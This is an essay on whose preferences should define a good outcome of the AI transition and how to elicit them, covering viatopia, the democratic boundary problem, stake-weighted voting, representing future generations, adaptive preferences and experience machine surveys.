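# Whose preferences define a successful AI transition, and how they could be elicited

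## What has to be decided, and why people disagree

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over most of the work that people now do and many of the decisions they now make. Nobody knows how fast or how far it will go, and forecasting can't settle what would count as a good outcome. Leaders of the companies that build these systems tend to answer that question with a list of benefits. The essay *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* surveys such answers and finds much the same items each time: cured diseases, plentiful energy, better education, less work and more wealth. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at any intellectual task.) The list leaves out who would govern such a world, as well as goods like status, which stay scarce however rich everyone becomes.

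Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, made the boldest version of this promise at the White House in September 2026. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, reports that he predicted an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income", and better medical care for everyone in the world than anyone at the meeting could get that day. He was describing post-scarcity, a condition in which goods and services are so plentiful that nobody has to work to live well.

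Yet many people say they do not want a world like this when a survey describes it to them. They object to being peripheral, with others providing for them while neither production nor decisions depend on them, though few object to the wealth. Either they are wrong about what they would like once they had it, and the job is to inform them, or the promise leaves out something that matters to them, and somebody has to change the plan.

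### Criterion, forecast, policy

A success criterion is a stated test for judging whether an outcome of the AI transition is good, acceptable or a failure. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and a policy is something a government or company does to bring about an outcome. People often confuse the three in public arguments about AI.

Musk sees an 80% chance that people will not need jobs and will have all they need, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects nearly the reverse. He says that after superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human ability in every field), people will be "much busier" than they thought they were supposed to be (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to...*). Even if one of them turns out to be right, that wouldn't settle whether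 the busy world or the idle one is better. Altman also predicts that people will complain about the work and "secretly" be happy, but this is a guess about their preferences and can't replace asking them.

Whether a policy would work is also a separate question from whether its goal is good. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* quotes the economist Sanyal, who thinks a universal high income would bankrupt any government that tried it. If Sanyal is right, the policy would fail, but someone could accept that and still think a world where everyone had a high income would be a good one.

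Someone who tells a pollster "I don't want that future" might mean that they don't think it will happen, that they distrust the plan for getting there, or that they would dislike it even if it came about exactly as promised. Only the last is a preference in the sense that matters for defining success, which is a ranking of one option above another, supposing both were available. Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people prefer, from a five-minute questionnaire to an assembly that meets for months. Because the answers will conflict, any decision based on them also needs legitimacy, meaning that people who disagree with the decision have reason to accept it.

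### An end state, or a place to choose from

Some criteria define success as a world with particular features. Others define it as a position from which people can choose well later, and leave largely open what they should choose. *Mapping Positive Visions* calls these "destination" and "generator" visions, and notes that a destination makes sense only if its backers already know what to aim for or can find out before they commit.

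The best-known recent proposal of the generator kind is the philosopher William MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026). MacAskill coined the title word, from the Latin for "by way of", for an intermediate stage from which a society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. A teenager who has no idea what to do in life can still see that an education will keep options open. Similarly, a society might know that it wants very low risk of catastrophe, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and habits of argument in which better ideas win. MacAskill's provisional list also includes material abundance, but it does not include being needed.

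The footnotes to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, give a precise definition. If all the ways things could go from today are ranked from worst to best, the "best feasible outcome" is the one at the 99.99th percentile, and it has a value of 1. A society is a viatopia if the expected value of its future, meaning the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability, is at least 0.5. A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 0.9 and a 40% chance of one worth nothing scores 0.54 and qualifies, but at even odds it would score only 0.45. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives rough personal estimates of a better than 80% chance that we survive the century and, if we do, a future less than a tenth as good as the best feasible one. Those estimates put the present below 0.1, far short of the 0.5 threshold.

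This definition counts the whole history of a society as an "outcome", so a person who thinks a dictator's good deeds can never add up to a good future may rate such a future lower because of how it came about. The probabilities are those of an ideally well-informed observer, and the values are those of the correct moral view or, for people who doubt there is one, the view a person would reach after ideal reflection. Neither view is the same as what the public says it wants, so a future could satisfy nearly everybody alive and still do badly by this definition. MacAskill thinks the utopia most people would describe, a society like ours with the worst flaws gone and plenty of what we currently want, might fall far short of the best we could reach.

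Viatopia generalises an older idea that MacAskill developed with Toby Ord, the author of *The Precipice* (2020). In Ord's plan, humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low, then holds a "long reflection" on what is worth doing, and then does it. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that nobody has to work out now which worlds would be best, so long as we avoid those that are clearly among the worst. Estimates of how long the reflection should last, collected in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Long reflection*, range from "centuries (or more)" in Ord's book to "perhaps... a million years" in a 2018 interview with MacAskill. MacAskill now thinks that superintelligence might do the thinking quickly enough to make it much shorter.

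MacAskill's case for aiming at a position rests on the failures of two alternatives. One is utopian planning, which means choosing an ideal society and working towards it. Thinkers since Plato have confidently done this, and later generations have usually found the results repellent. There is no reason to expect our own plans to be judged more favourably, and with powerful AI the mistake could also be permanent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill gives the example of someone who builds a favourite moral theory into an AI system and hands the world over to it.

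The other alternative is piecemeal improvement, which Karl Popper recommended as a cure for utopianism. It means finding the most urgent problem, fixing it, and moving to the next. MacAskill objects that the AI transition will bring many huge problems at once and that this method cannot rank them, so it cannot settle whether to speed AI up to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain security and wisdom. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that anyone would consider an AI that might kill everyone soon an urgent problem. MacAskill answered that such a risk is harder to assess than visible evils like poverty, and that the piecemeal view offers no way of weighing the two. This seems a little unfair to Popper. A piecemeal reformer could put the problems that are hardest to undo at the top of the list, and would then do much of what MacAskill recommends.

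Wiblin also asked whether viatopia is "slightly vacuous", and MacAskill granted that it is more a framework for organising thought than a substantive answer. Its substance is in the questions it raises about how widely to spread power, which beings should have any, when to make the major decisions, and what procedure to use.

### Who chooses in the meantime

Delaying the decision is also a choice, made by whoever holds power in the meantime. The economist Robin Hanson made a version of this argument in 2021 on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that millions of small, ordinary decisions add up to irreversible change over a few decades, so preventing such change for centuries would take global coordination far more intrusive than anything needed to prevent a nuclear war. Hanson thinks this would amount to world government. People would also get used to a static world and come to think it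 ideal. If ending the period of reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever.

Others find the plan circular. Reducing the risk of catastrophe to near zero would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about global governance and the use of technology, and the reflection was supposed to be about those same decisions.

Hanson's argument is strong against the literal long reflection, which would require centuries of restraint, but weaker against viatopia, which allows change as long as it doesn't close off too much. The problem of the interim remains, though, and the AI transition makes it more pressing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI-driven research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession.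 MacAskill opposes halting AI training now because he thinks less scrupulous developers would catch up. He would prefer to slow down once AI is doing AI research. That point may be close or already past. According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026), Anthropic said in June that its model Claude was responsible for more than 80% of the code the company accepted.

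Some people are already making these choices. MacAskill told Wiblin that as people hand more of their decisions to AI systems, "a handful of AI companies" determine how those systems use their discretion. Bucar (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, argues that technology leaders' beliefs about the ultimate future are shaping development behind closed doors. MacAskill's remedy is to spread power widely, since any single ruler probably has the wrong values and, with no equals to argue with, is unlikely to improve them. That is reasonable, but someone still has to distribute the power. One reader of the newsletter complained about its ambiguous "we", writing that if "we" were capable of a productive discussion about where to go, "we" would have had it already. MacAskill likes the comparison with the American constitutional convention, where about forty men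 agreed on procedures and left the outcomes open, but no women or enslaved people took part. A definition of success that only describes a position from which to choose later must still specify whose preferences set the terms.

### Four futures

Four simplified futures will serve as examples throughout.

- In the *jobs future*, AI does much of the work, but people keep paid work that is needed, with shorter hours. Total wealth may be lower than it could be, if people keep some jobs that machines would do more cheaply.
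- In the *abundance future*, AI does nearly all the work and everyone has a high income, much as Musk describes. People are peripheral.
- In the *limited-AI future*, nobody builds the most capable systems. People stay in charge of work and government, and forgo the wealth and the medicine those systems would have brought.
- In the *separate-communities future*, different groups live under different arrangements, and anyone may leave one for another. The philosopher Robert Nozick called a scheme of this sort a "meta-utopia", and MacAskill counts it as one possible viatopia.

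Unlike the other three futures, the separate-communities future sets a rule for moving between ways of life but leaves the ways of life themselves open. The others are end states, at least as described, though a society could try one for a time and then decide against it.

### Four objections to abundance

People may turn down the abundance future for different reasons. Someone who says "I don't want a world that has no need of me" could have any of at least four objections, and can hold one without the others.

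One worry is that the income would be insecure. Musk suggested a universal high income in 2024 without detailing how it would work (Fortune, 2026). Even Vinod Khosla, a sympathetic investor, says in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that money will cease to matter "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Someone whose only worry is insecurity would accept the abundance future if the income were guaranteed well enough. The relevant evidence concerns public finances, how long past benefits have lasted, and what people do when they receive a dependable income.

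A guarantee doesn't help someone who fears there would be nothing left that needs doing. Musk concedes that even in the "benign scenario", the question will be whether life has meaning when computers and robots do everything better. The relevant evidence is about what work gives people besides pay, and whether those who live without working, such as retired people or heirs, find the same things elsewhere.

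Another fear is that people would not run their own lives. A person could be rich and busy and still have an AI system decide where they live, what medical treatment they get and which laws they live under. In November 2026, three AI leaders discussed the political side of this fear. EconoTimes reports Altman saying that people should not willingly hand over decisions about humanity's direction, and Alexandr Wang of Meta worrying that people may lose the ability to steer whether or not they consent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that AI could do bounded jobs such as drug design on its own, but that efficiency or safety would not make its public decisions legitimate. To test this objection, researchers would want to know which decisions people are glad to delegate, which they insist on keeping, and whether they can take back those they delegated.

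The last objection is that people could no longer resist those in power, even if they kept control of their daily lives. A kind government that needed neither their labour nor their taxes might let them live as they please, but they would have little to bargain with if it stopped being kind. Some researchers call the slow version of this gradual disempowerment. Satisfaction surveys would reveal almost nothing about it, because people might be very satisfied until the government began to mistreat them. The evidence has to come from history and political science, above all from how rulers have treated populations they did not need.

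If a survey records only that someone rejects the abundance future, we cannot tell whether they doubt its guarantees, fear being useless, or fear losing their power to resist. Each reason calls for a different change. Better guarantees would win over the first group, but perhaps nobody else. People who fear uselessness might prefer the jobs future, and those who fear losing power might prefer the limited-AI future, even if it meant much less wealth.

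Anyone who sets a success criterion has to decide whom to ask, and then which of their preferences to count. The next step is to ask them and check their answers against what is known about work and basic income. People may change their minds once they have good information and time to argue, so they should then deliberate, in small or large groups. Finally, someone must combine the answers that still conflict and give the result enough authority that people whose preferences lost out will accept it.

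## Deciding who is asked

A pollster who asks whether people would accept the abundance future might get one answer from an AI company's customers, another from Americans, and a third from humanity as a whole. The choice of constituency, the set of people or other beings whose preferences count, therefore partly determines the result.

Democracies already face the problem of deciding who should vote on a question. In 1998, voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement. Great Britain held no referendum, and its government spoke for its citizens. An estimated 96% of Northern Ireland's Catholics supported the treaty, but only 52% of its Protestants did. Sincere democrats could disagree about who should have voted. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, the philosopher Arrhenius notes that an old-style Unionist might have wanted the whole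 United Kingdom to vote, and that an Irish nationalist would have called that boundary arbitrary.

### Users and host citizens

An AI company can most easily ask its own users. It knows how to reach them, and they know the product and can say sensible things about how a chatbot should behave. But they or their employers chose the product, so asking only users leaves out people who refuse to use AI, cannot afford it or have lost a job to it. These people have as much at stake in the choice among the four futures as any subscriber. Samples of users are also skewed in ways that collecting more answers does not correct.

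Citizens of the states that host the developers, chiefly the United States and China, are more serious candidates, since their governments can stop a company or tax it. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) gives another reason to favour existing states. The minority loses in a single vote, but over many votes in a stable group with overlapping interests, most people win some of the time, and enough solidarity may develop that the losers comply without force. Some states have this solidarity, but the world as a whole has little of it.

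If only host citizens are asked, they could choose something that harms everyone else. Arrhenius imagines the US government choosing between a nuclear test over Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, and one near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. Americans vote in a referendum and choose the border. In a real case, Sweden's parliament controlled the siting of the Barsebäck nuclear plant, just across the water from Copenhagen, and the Danes had hardly any say. An American vote for the abundance future would be similar if Americans got the high income and workers in Manila lost their wages. As Fung and Gray describe it, a democracy's decisions profoundly affect such outsiders, but its territorial structure gives them no democratic way to protect their interests.

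### Affected, subjected, or weighted by stake

These complaints rest on the all-affected principle, the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) restates an expansive version he first set out in 2007, in which the electorate should include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda. He includes all possible decisions because who is actually affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. This definition covers almost everyone, and Goodin accepts the implication that ideally everyone in the world would vote on everything.

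He thinks including too many people would do no harm, because those with no interest in a question would vote at random and not change the outcome. That assumes people vote purely on their interests, which is hard to believe here because many people have strong views about how strangers ought to live.

Miller doubts that being affected by a decision is enough to entitle someone to a vote on it. Job applicants have a lot at stake in an appointment, but they don't sit on the selection committee, which owes them only fair consideration. Likewise, whoever decides about AI might owe a Kenyan farmer careful attention without owing the farmer a vote. Miller thinks the all-subjected principle is usually the better guide to who should vote. It gives a say to those who must obey a decision, because laws shape people's lives and a vote offers some protection against domination.

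Arrhenius argues that this may be no narrower, even though it sounds so. Someone who has never been to South Africa could be prosecuted if they went there and broke the law, so in a sense South African law already binds everyone. Miller replies that subjection counts only if it actually adds or removes options in a person's life. Miller's reading seems better, though it may not keep the constituency small for long. If a hospital in Nairobi comes to rely on a model trained by a company in California, the company's choices could shape patients' lives about as much as many laws do.

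In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey make inclusion a matter of degree by proposing that each person's power be proportional to their stake, meaning how much the choice would change their prospects of flourishing. Feeling strongly about the choice does not by itself give someone a stake. Suppose that the abundance future would make 60 people better off by one unit each and 40 people worse off by three units each. It would win a simple majority vote by 60 to 40 but lose by 120 to 60 if votes were weighted by stake.

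Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general result of this kind. Suppose I(x) measures how well option x serves a person's interests, and each person's vote between x and y has the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, where f is a concave function, so that a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. If everyone votes for their own interests, the option with the larger total of f(I) across everyone always wins. Because totals can be ranked, this rules out the cycles that can occur in ordinary majority voting, in which one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The vote is still needed because an official may know that miners have a lot at stake in the closure of a mine without knowing how many of them want it closed.

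Setting the weights is difficult for the AI transition. Comparing a cancer patient's stake in faster medicine with a carpenter's stake in being needed requires a theory of what makes a life go well, and informing that theory is a large part of what the elicitation was meant to do. *The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses a proposal from Goodin and Tanasoca that avoids this measurement by giving everyone the same total amount of voting power to spread across decisions as they like. The proposal works better for a long series of decisions than for a single large one.

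Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes where stakes are roughly equal, which they think is a reasonable assumption for major elections. The same seems true worldwide of the choice among the four futures, since almost everyone could gain or lose a great deal. All living people therefore seem the best default group to ask what counts as success, even if users or citizens can settle narrower questions.

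### A vote on who may vote

Adopting that default by a vote requires first deciding who can vote. This is known as the boundary problem, and the political theorist Frederick Whelan described it in 1983. If the people affected are to decide, someone must first decide who is affected. Making that decision democratically would require another electorate, which would also have to be chosen, and so on without end. Whelan called this a logical and procedural impossibility.

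Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that the first step is mistaken because who is affected depends on the facts and on a theory of people's interests, not on a vote. Utilitarians, similarly, do not vote on what well-being is. He adds that the regress obviously ends when everybody is included.

This answers the logical puzzle, but somebody still has to apply the theory, and that person may have an interest in the result. Goodin gives a cautionary example in a chapter of *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (ed. Bowman, 2022). Before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, a radical newspaper trusted that the middle classes, once they had the vote, would help workers to get it, but they were slow to do so.

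Other replies give up the search for one correct electorate. Miller would choose groups that are likely to work well as democracies, and would settle who decides, where the decision applies and which issues it covers as a single question. If a group has the wrong members for an issue, the remedy may be to take the issue away from the group rather than change its members. More radical theorists would let the people excluded by any boundary challenge it. Miller worries that a democracy whose membership is always in dispute could not make coherent decisions, but this is less of a problem for an elicitation, which can be repeated with a different sample. Anyone running an elicitation would do well to publish the reasons for leaving anyone out, and to start with a wide group, because people with nothing at stake can decline to take part but people who are left out cannot add themselves.

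### A thousand seats

Even a worldwide constituency needs a rule for allocating seats. Goodin mentions campaigners who want a second chamber of the United Nations, directly elected and apportioned by population. If it had 1,000 seats, each would represent about 8.2 million people, based on the UN's 2024 projection of about 8.23 billion people in mid-2025. If the seats were instead divided equally among the 193 member states, following the principle of one state, one vote, each state would get about 5.2.

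| State | Population (2025) | Seats by population | Seats by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,464 million | 178 | 5.2 |
| China | 1,416 million | 172 | 5.2 |
| United States | 347 million | 42 | 5.2 |
| Tuvalu | about 9,500 | 0.001 | 5.2 |

India and China together would have 350 seats if seats were allocated by population and about ten if every state had the same number. Tuvalu would need nearly 870 times its current population to get one seat under the population rule, but if states counted equally, each Tuvaluan would have about 154,000 times the weight of each Indian. The United States and China, the two main hosts of AI developers, would hold 214 seats by population, leaving nearly four-fifths of the chamber to other countries.

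The population rule is the better fit for a success criterion, because such a criterion concerns how people's lives go. States do matter if the question is whether a country can keep its own way of life, and a separate consultation of small states could cover that. Neither rule determines how delegates are chosen. If the government appointed all 172 Chinese delegates, it would in effect cast a block vote, while 172 people chosen by lottery would probably disagree with one another.

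Miller warns that plans to democratise the UN look less attractive once one thinks about the decisions that would result, and Goodin concedes that a global democracy may be politically impossible. An elicitation needs much less, because its thousand delegates would only have to say what they prefer, not govern.

### People not yet born

The transition will also shape the lives of people who cannot take part. Goodin calls future people "ontologically disenfranchised", because no one can vote before existing. A guardian usually speaks for those who cannot speak for themselves. Parents may speak well enough for young children, and some theorists would give them extra votes to do so. Goodin suspects that grandparents would be more disinterested. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would rather spread the children's share over the whole electorate, since parents have no special insight into their children's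 long-term political interests.

Guardianship weakens over generations. If everyone has two children, a person has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, about 300 years later (Goodin mistakenly gives 256), and each of them has 1,024 ancestors from the original generation. Nobody can be expected to feel a parent's concern for so many strangers. Goodin therefore prefers public duties to future generations, written into law, with a commissioner who can complain when the state breaches them. A majority could still abolish the office, but he thinks this would be undemocratic.

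Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now, so leaving them out does not breach the all-affected principle. Views like this are often defended on the grounds that different policies lead to different people being born, and nobody is worse off under a policy without which they would not have existed. Even if he is right, it would be odd to conclude that a miserable future matters less because the people in it would not otherwise have existed. His argument also does not cover children already born, and the transition may be over within their lifetimes.

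Researchers in Japan have tried to represent future people through a method called Future Design, which asks some participants to act as an "imaginary future generation" and negotiate on its behalf. Kamijo and colleagues tested it with a laboratory game in *Negotiating with the Future*. Groups standing for successive generations chose between a larger payment for themselves and a sustainable option that left more for later groups. Groups with a negotiator for future generations chose the sustainable option 60% of the time, compared with 28% for groups without one.

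The town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, applied the method to a real plan in 2015. In six meetings over half a year, people speaking for the present negotiated a plan for 2060 with people speaking for the future (Hara, 2019). Osaka University reports that Yahaba used the method again in 2017, and in 2019 for the town's main administrative plan. It also found that many participants in one such exercise came to share both viewpoints. *Consumers’ values and preferences for long-term policies in multifaceted rice production* (Nakagawa, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took the perspective of people in 2050.

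The game is good evidence that a spokesperson can make a group more patient, but much weaker evidence that the spokesperson knows what later people will want, because the experimenters had already settled which option was better for the future. Nobody can do that for the AI transition. One participant might imagine the people of 2060 as content to be peripheral, while another might imagine them as furious that their grandparents gave their power away. Future Design can add these arguments to a deliberation, but no one should count them as votes from people in 2060.

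### Animals and AI systems

Animals can suffer or benefit from what people decide, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have trustees represent the interests of beings that cannot represent themselves. Counting each animal equally with each person wouldn't work, since farms kill roughly ten times as many land animals each year as there are people alive. It is more workable to let someone submit evidence on the animals' behalf, as courts already allow for environmental interests.

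AI systems would raise the same question if they could have experiences that go well or badly for them. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about computer systems with subjective experience. Their median estimates were a 20% chance that someone creates such a system by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Asked to assume that the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040, the experts expected that within five years such systems could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. They expected companies to create most of them, especially in the United States and China. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take the possibility seriously.

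A capacity for welfare might not be enough to qualify an AI system for a vote. In the volume Bowman edited, Beckman and Rosenberg argue that a system would need both patiency (roughly, having interests that others can harm) and agency (the ability to act on its own judgement). They are unsure whether any system will ever have both.

If some AI systems had votes, their makers could multiply those votes. A billion new voters would take 108 of the 1,000 seats, and the American share would fall from 42 to 38. Parents can also add to the electorate, but a child takes some 18 years to reach voting age and may well disagree with them, whereas a company could copy a system overnight and train every copy to want what the company wants. Weighting votes by stake would not prevent this, because each copy might have a real stake. The obvious safeguard is to fix the systems' total share of power in advance,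 however many copies exist, and give it to trustees who are independent of the makers. This would be unfair to the systems if there were a billion of them with interests like ours. That risk still seems better than letting companies manufacture a majority, provided the systems are legally protected from mistreatment in the meantime.

### A vote or a veto

Someone who votes against the abundance future and loses will have to live in it anyway. Some people think that a change this grave and irreversible needs the consent of each person affected, which would give everyone a veto rather than just a vote. Medicine offers a model, since a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds and however many other people approve. The AI transition could change a person's life more than most operations, so it may seem that nobody should impose it on people who have not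 agreed.

If everyone had to consent, almost nothing could go ahead. Even if only one person in a million refused, there would be more than 8,000 refusals. A patient who declines surgery bears most of the consequences, while a person who vetoed AI would be deciding for everyone who wanted the medicine it could help develop. Someone dying of a disease that faster research would have cured never consented to the delay. If grave, irreversible harm requires consent, then the status quo requires it too, and no option will get it from everyone.

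A defender of the veto could answer that building AI is an act and refraining from building it is not. This has some merit, since we usually judge people more harshly for causing harm than for failing to prevent it. But the limited-AI future would require governments to stop the people who wanted to build, perhaps for decades, and that is also an imposition.

Personal vetoes make more sense for personal matters. Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat a right to refuse as a form of power, and would give individuals full power over matters in which only they have a stake, such as their thoughts and bodies. A majority that chose the abundance future would still have no right to force a brain implant on anyone.

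For shared matters, Goodin favours supermajorities on "big decisions" such as constitutional amendments. But a supermajority rule favours whatever happens by default. A 40% minority could block advanced AI if building it required a two-thirds vote, or keep it legal if banning it did. It would be fairer to require the larger majority for any choice that later voters could not undo. Goodin argues that no electorate may bind its successors, which counts against putting an AI system permanently in charge and equally against a ban that nobody could lift. Until one side won two-thirds, the default would be whichever course was easiest to reverse, perhaps a pause with an end date or a limited release that governments could withdraw.

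In the separate-communities future, people have a right to leave instead of a veto, so they can refuse an arrangement for themselves without forbidding it to others. This works only while they have somewhere else to go and the richest and best-armed community chooses to respect other communities' borders.

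## Deciding which preferences count

Suppose an interviewer describes the abundance future to Ruth, a carpenter in her fifties, tells her to assume that the income is secure, and asks whether she would accept that future. Ruth says no, because she wants to be needed. Someone must decide what to record as her preference. It could be what she says, what she does, what she would think after a weekend of discussion, or what she would think if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned perfectly.

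### Four versions of Ruth's answer

Her stated preference is the "no" she gave the interviewer. Ruth probably knows her own mind better than a researcher does, and she can complain if someone misreports it. Researchers can also use surveys to ask about worlds that nobody has lived in. But Ruth gives up nothing by answering, she may never have considered the question before, and her answer can change with the wording, for example if she is asked whether the world would be better instead of whether she would accept it. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, an experiment on how generously people treat both, used games with real money because people's stated intentions do not always match what they do when money is at stake.

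Ruth's behaviour, which an economist might look at instead, is poor evidence of what she wants for society. She buys a weekly lottery ticket, turns down overtime and furnishes her house with factory-made tables, so her revealed preference seems to be for less work and fewer carpenters. But nobody has ever offered her the abundance future, and people can buy things that undermine what they want for society. Suppose that 1,000 carpenters would each pay £5,000 to keep their trade alive, and that each can save £200 by buying a factory-made table. If each purchase lowers the trade's chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected cost to the buyer is only £5, so they all buy. Each saves £200 but loses a trade they valued at £5,000. They could consistently buy the tables and vote for a law to protect the trade.

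Ruth's considered preference is what she prefers after receiving balanced information and discussing it with others. She might learn that people could still make furniture in the abundance future, and decide that this is enough for her, or that it misses the point. Either way, she could explain her view and stand by it. But her answer may depend on who wrote the briefing, who else was in the room and who talked the most.

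Ruth's idealised preference is what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoning well. Nearly everyone accepts this standard for simple mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't help him. But nobody can observe what a perfectly informed Ruth would think about a whole way of life, so anyone who claims to have worked it out can present their own opinions as hers.

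Ruth's considered preference is the best default, because discussion can correct some of her errors while she is still available to say whether the record is wrong. Her first answer and her reasons should be recorded with it, so that anyone can see what the discussion changed.

### Wants that fit the circumstances

A weekend of discussion may not affect a preference that has been forming since childhood. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. An adaptive preference, in this sense, is one that someone has unknowingly adjusted to what they can get. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics did.

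The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to real lives in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One of her cases is Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala, in southern India. Women there earned less than men and had no chance of promotion, but Jayamma did not protest because she saw this as the way things were. Nussbaum argued that Jayamma's acceptance did not make the arrangement fair.

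Ruth has had to earn a living since she was sixteen. People who must work have good reason to learn to love it, and societies that need labour tend to praise it. Her wish to be needed might therefore be an adaptation to having to work, which would be a reason to discount it.

But the same argument applies to her grandchildren. If the abundance future arrives and a survey in 2080 finds 90% of people content, they might well have adapted whether the arrangement was good or bad, because they would have no jobs to return to and perhaps no power to change anything. Anyone who dismisses Ruth's love of work as adaptation cannot cite the contentment of people who never had the chance to work as evidence that the arrangement is good. Critics of abundance are also inconsistent if they trust Ruth's preferences but dismiss her grandchildren's.

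Under Elster's partial test, necessity cannot have produced a person's desire to do something if they are free not to do it. Ruth would pass if she won the lottery and kept making tables for customers. Someone living in the abundance future would need the opposite freedom, to leave for a place where other people depended on them. The separate-communities future is the only one of the four meant to provide both freedoms, though a right to leave is of little use to people who know nothing of life elsewhere.

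Nussbaum preferred not to rely on wants alone. She drew up a list of central capabilities, things that every society should enable people to do, whether or not they ask for them. It includes taking part in political choices and seeking employment on an equal basis with others. A future in which people were comfortable but had no political influence would fail this standard, however much they liked it. But somebody has to write the list, and Ruth may disagree with it. Using adaptation to throw out answers is also risky, because the charge is easiest to make against people who have had the fewest options. It would be safer to treat it as a reason to ask Ruth more questions, including what she would do if she no longer had to work.

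### The experience machine

Ruth may also be refusing the abundance future only because it is unfamiliar. The best evidence on this comes from a thought experiment in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You won't know that the experiences are artificial. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, and argued that they want to actually do things and be a certain kind of person, not only have the experience of it. If he was right, a world could supply every pleasure and still lack something people value.

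The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation: most people refuse to plug in, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for us in itself. The argument is therefore only as strong as the case against other explanations. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) reports that 66 of 79 students given the scenario chose reality. But about a third of those 66 gave reasons that the scenario had ruled out, such as the machine breaking down.

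De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question. He told students they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, one group learned nothing about their real lives, another learned they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third learned they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Only half of the third group chose Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. With 24 students in each group, though, the true share choosing Monaco could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

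In De Brigard's version, familiarity counts in favour of the machine. Weijers tried to remove the influence of familiarity by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly split his life equally between a machine and reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. A small majority thought Boris should choose the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that people might value reality but still think a large gain in pleasure outweighs it. Rowland's version made Boris's two possible lives equally happy, and nine in ten people chose reality.

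| Scenario | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's offer | 79 | 84% |
| Already in the machine, real life not described | 24 | 54% |
| Already in the machine, really in prison | 24 | 13% |
| Already in the machine, really rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | 77 | 45% |
| Boris, with equal pleasure | 81 | 90% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy severely criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland did ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. A bigger limitation is that Boris gave up nothing by living in reality in this version, so the result suggests that people place some value on reality but doesn't show how much.

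Status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are, probably explains some of the original refusals but is unlikely to explain them all. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) breaks down the gap of about 40 percentage points between Nozick's scenario and Weijers's own version of Boris. Removing distracting details accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and making the status quo neutral for another 12. In a newer survey of 140 Americans, 42% said that entering the machine would be best for them. The figure was 68% among 101 others who were told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, so much of what people want from reality seems to be contact with other people.

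Ruth's friends and her tables would be real in the abundance future, not simulated, so these experiments provide little evidence about the value of being needed. But they are a reason to be cautious about any survey in which most people reject an unfamiliar world. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes a study of electricity customers, some with reliable, expensive service and some with cheaper, less reliable service. About 60% of each group preferred the service they had, and only 6% wanted the other group's.

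A survey could check for this with what the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord call a reversal test. Half the sample would consider the abundance future as a proposal. The other half would imagine that their families had lived in it for three generations, and that a government now planned to bring back an economy that depended on human work. If both halves wanted to stay where they were, familiarity would explain much of their preference. Ruth's attachment to her present life would still matter, and it could be a good reason to make the transition slowly. But it would be a poor reason to keep the jobs future forever, since people born later would not share it.

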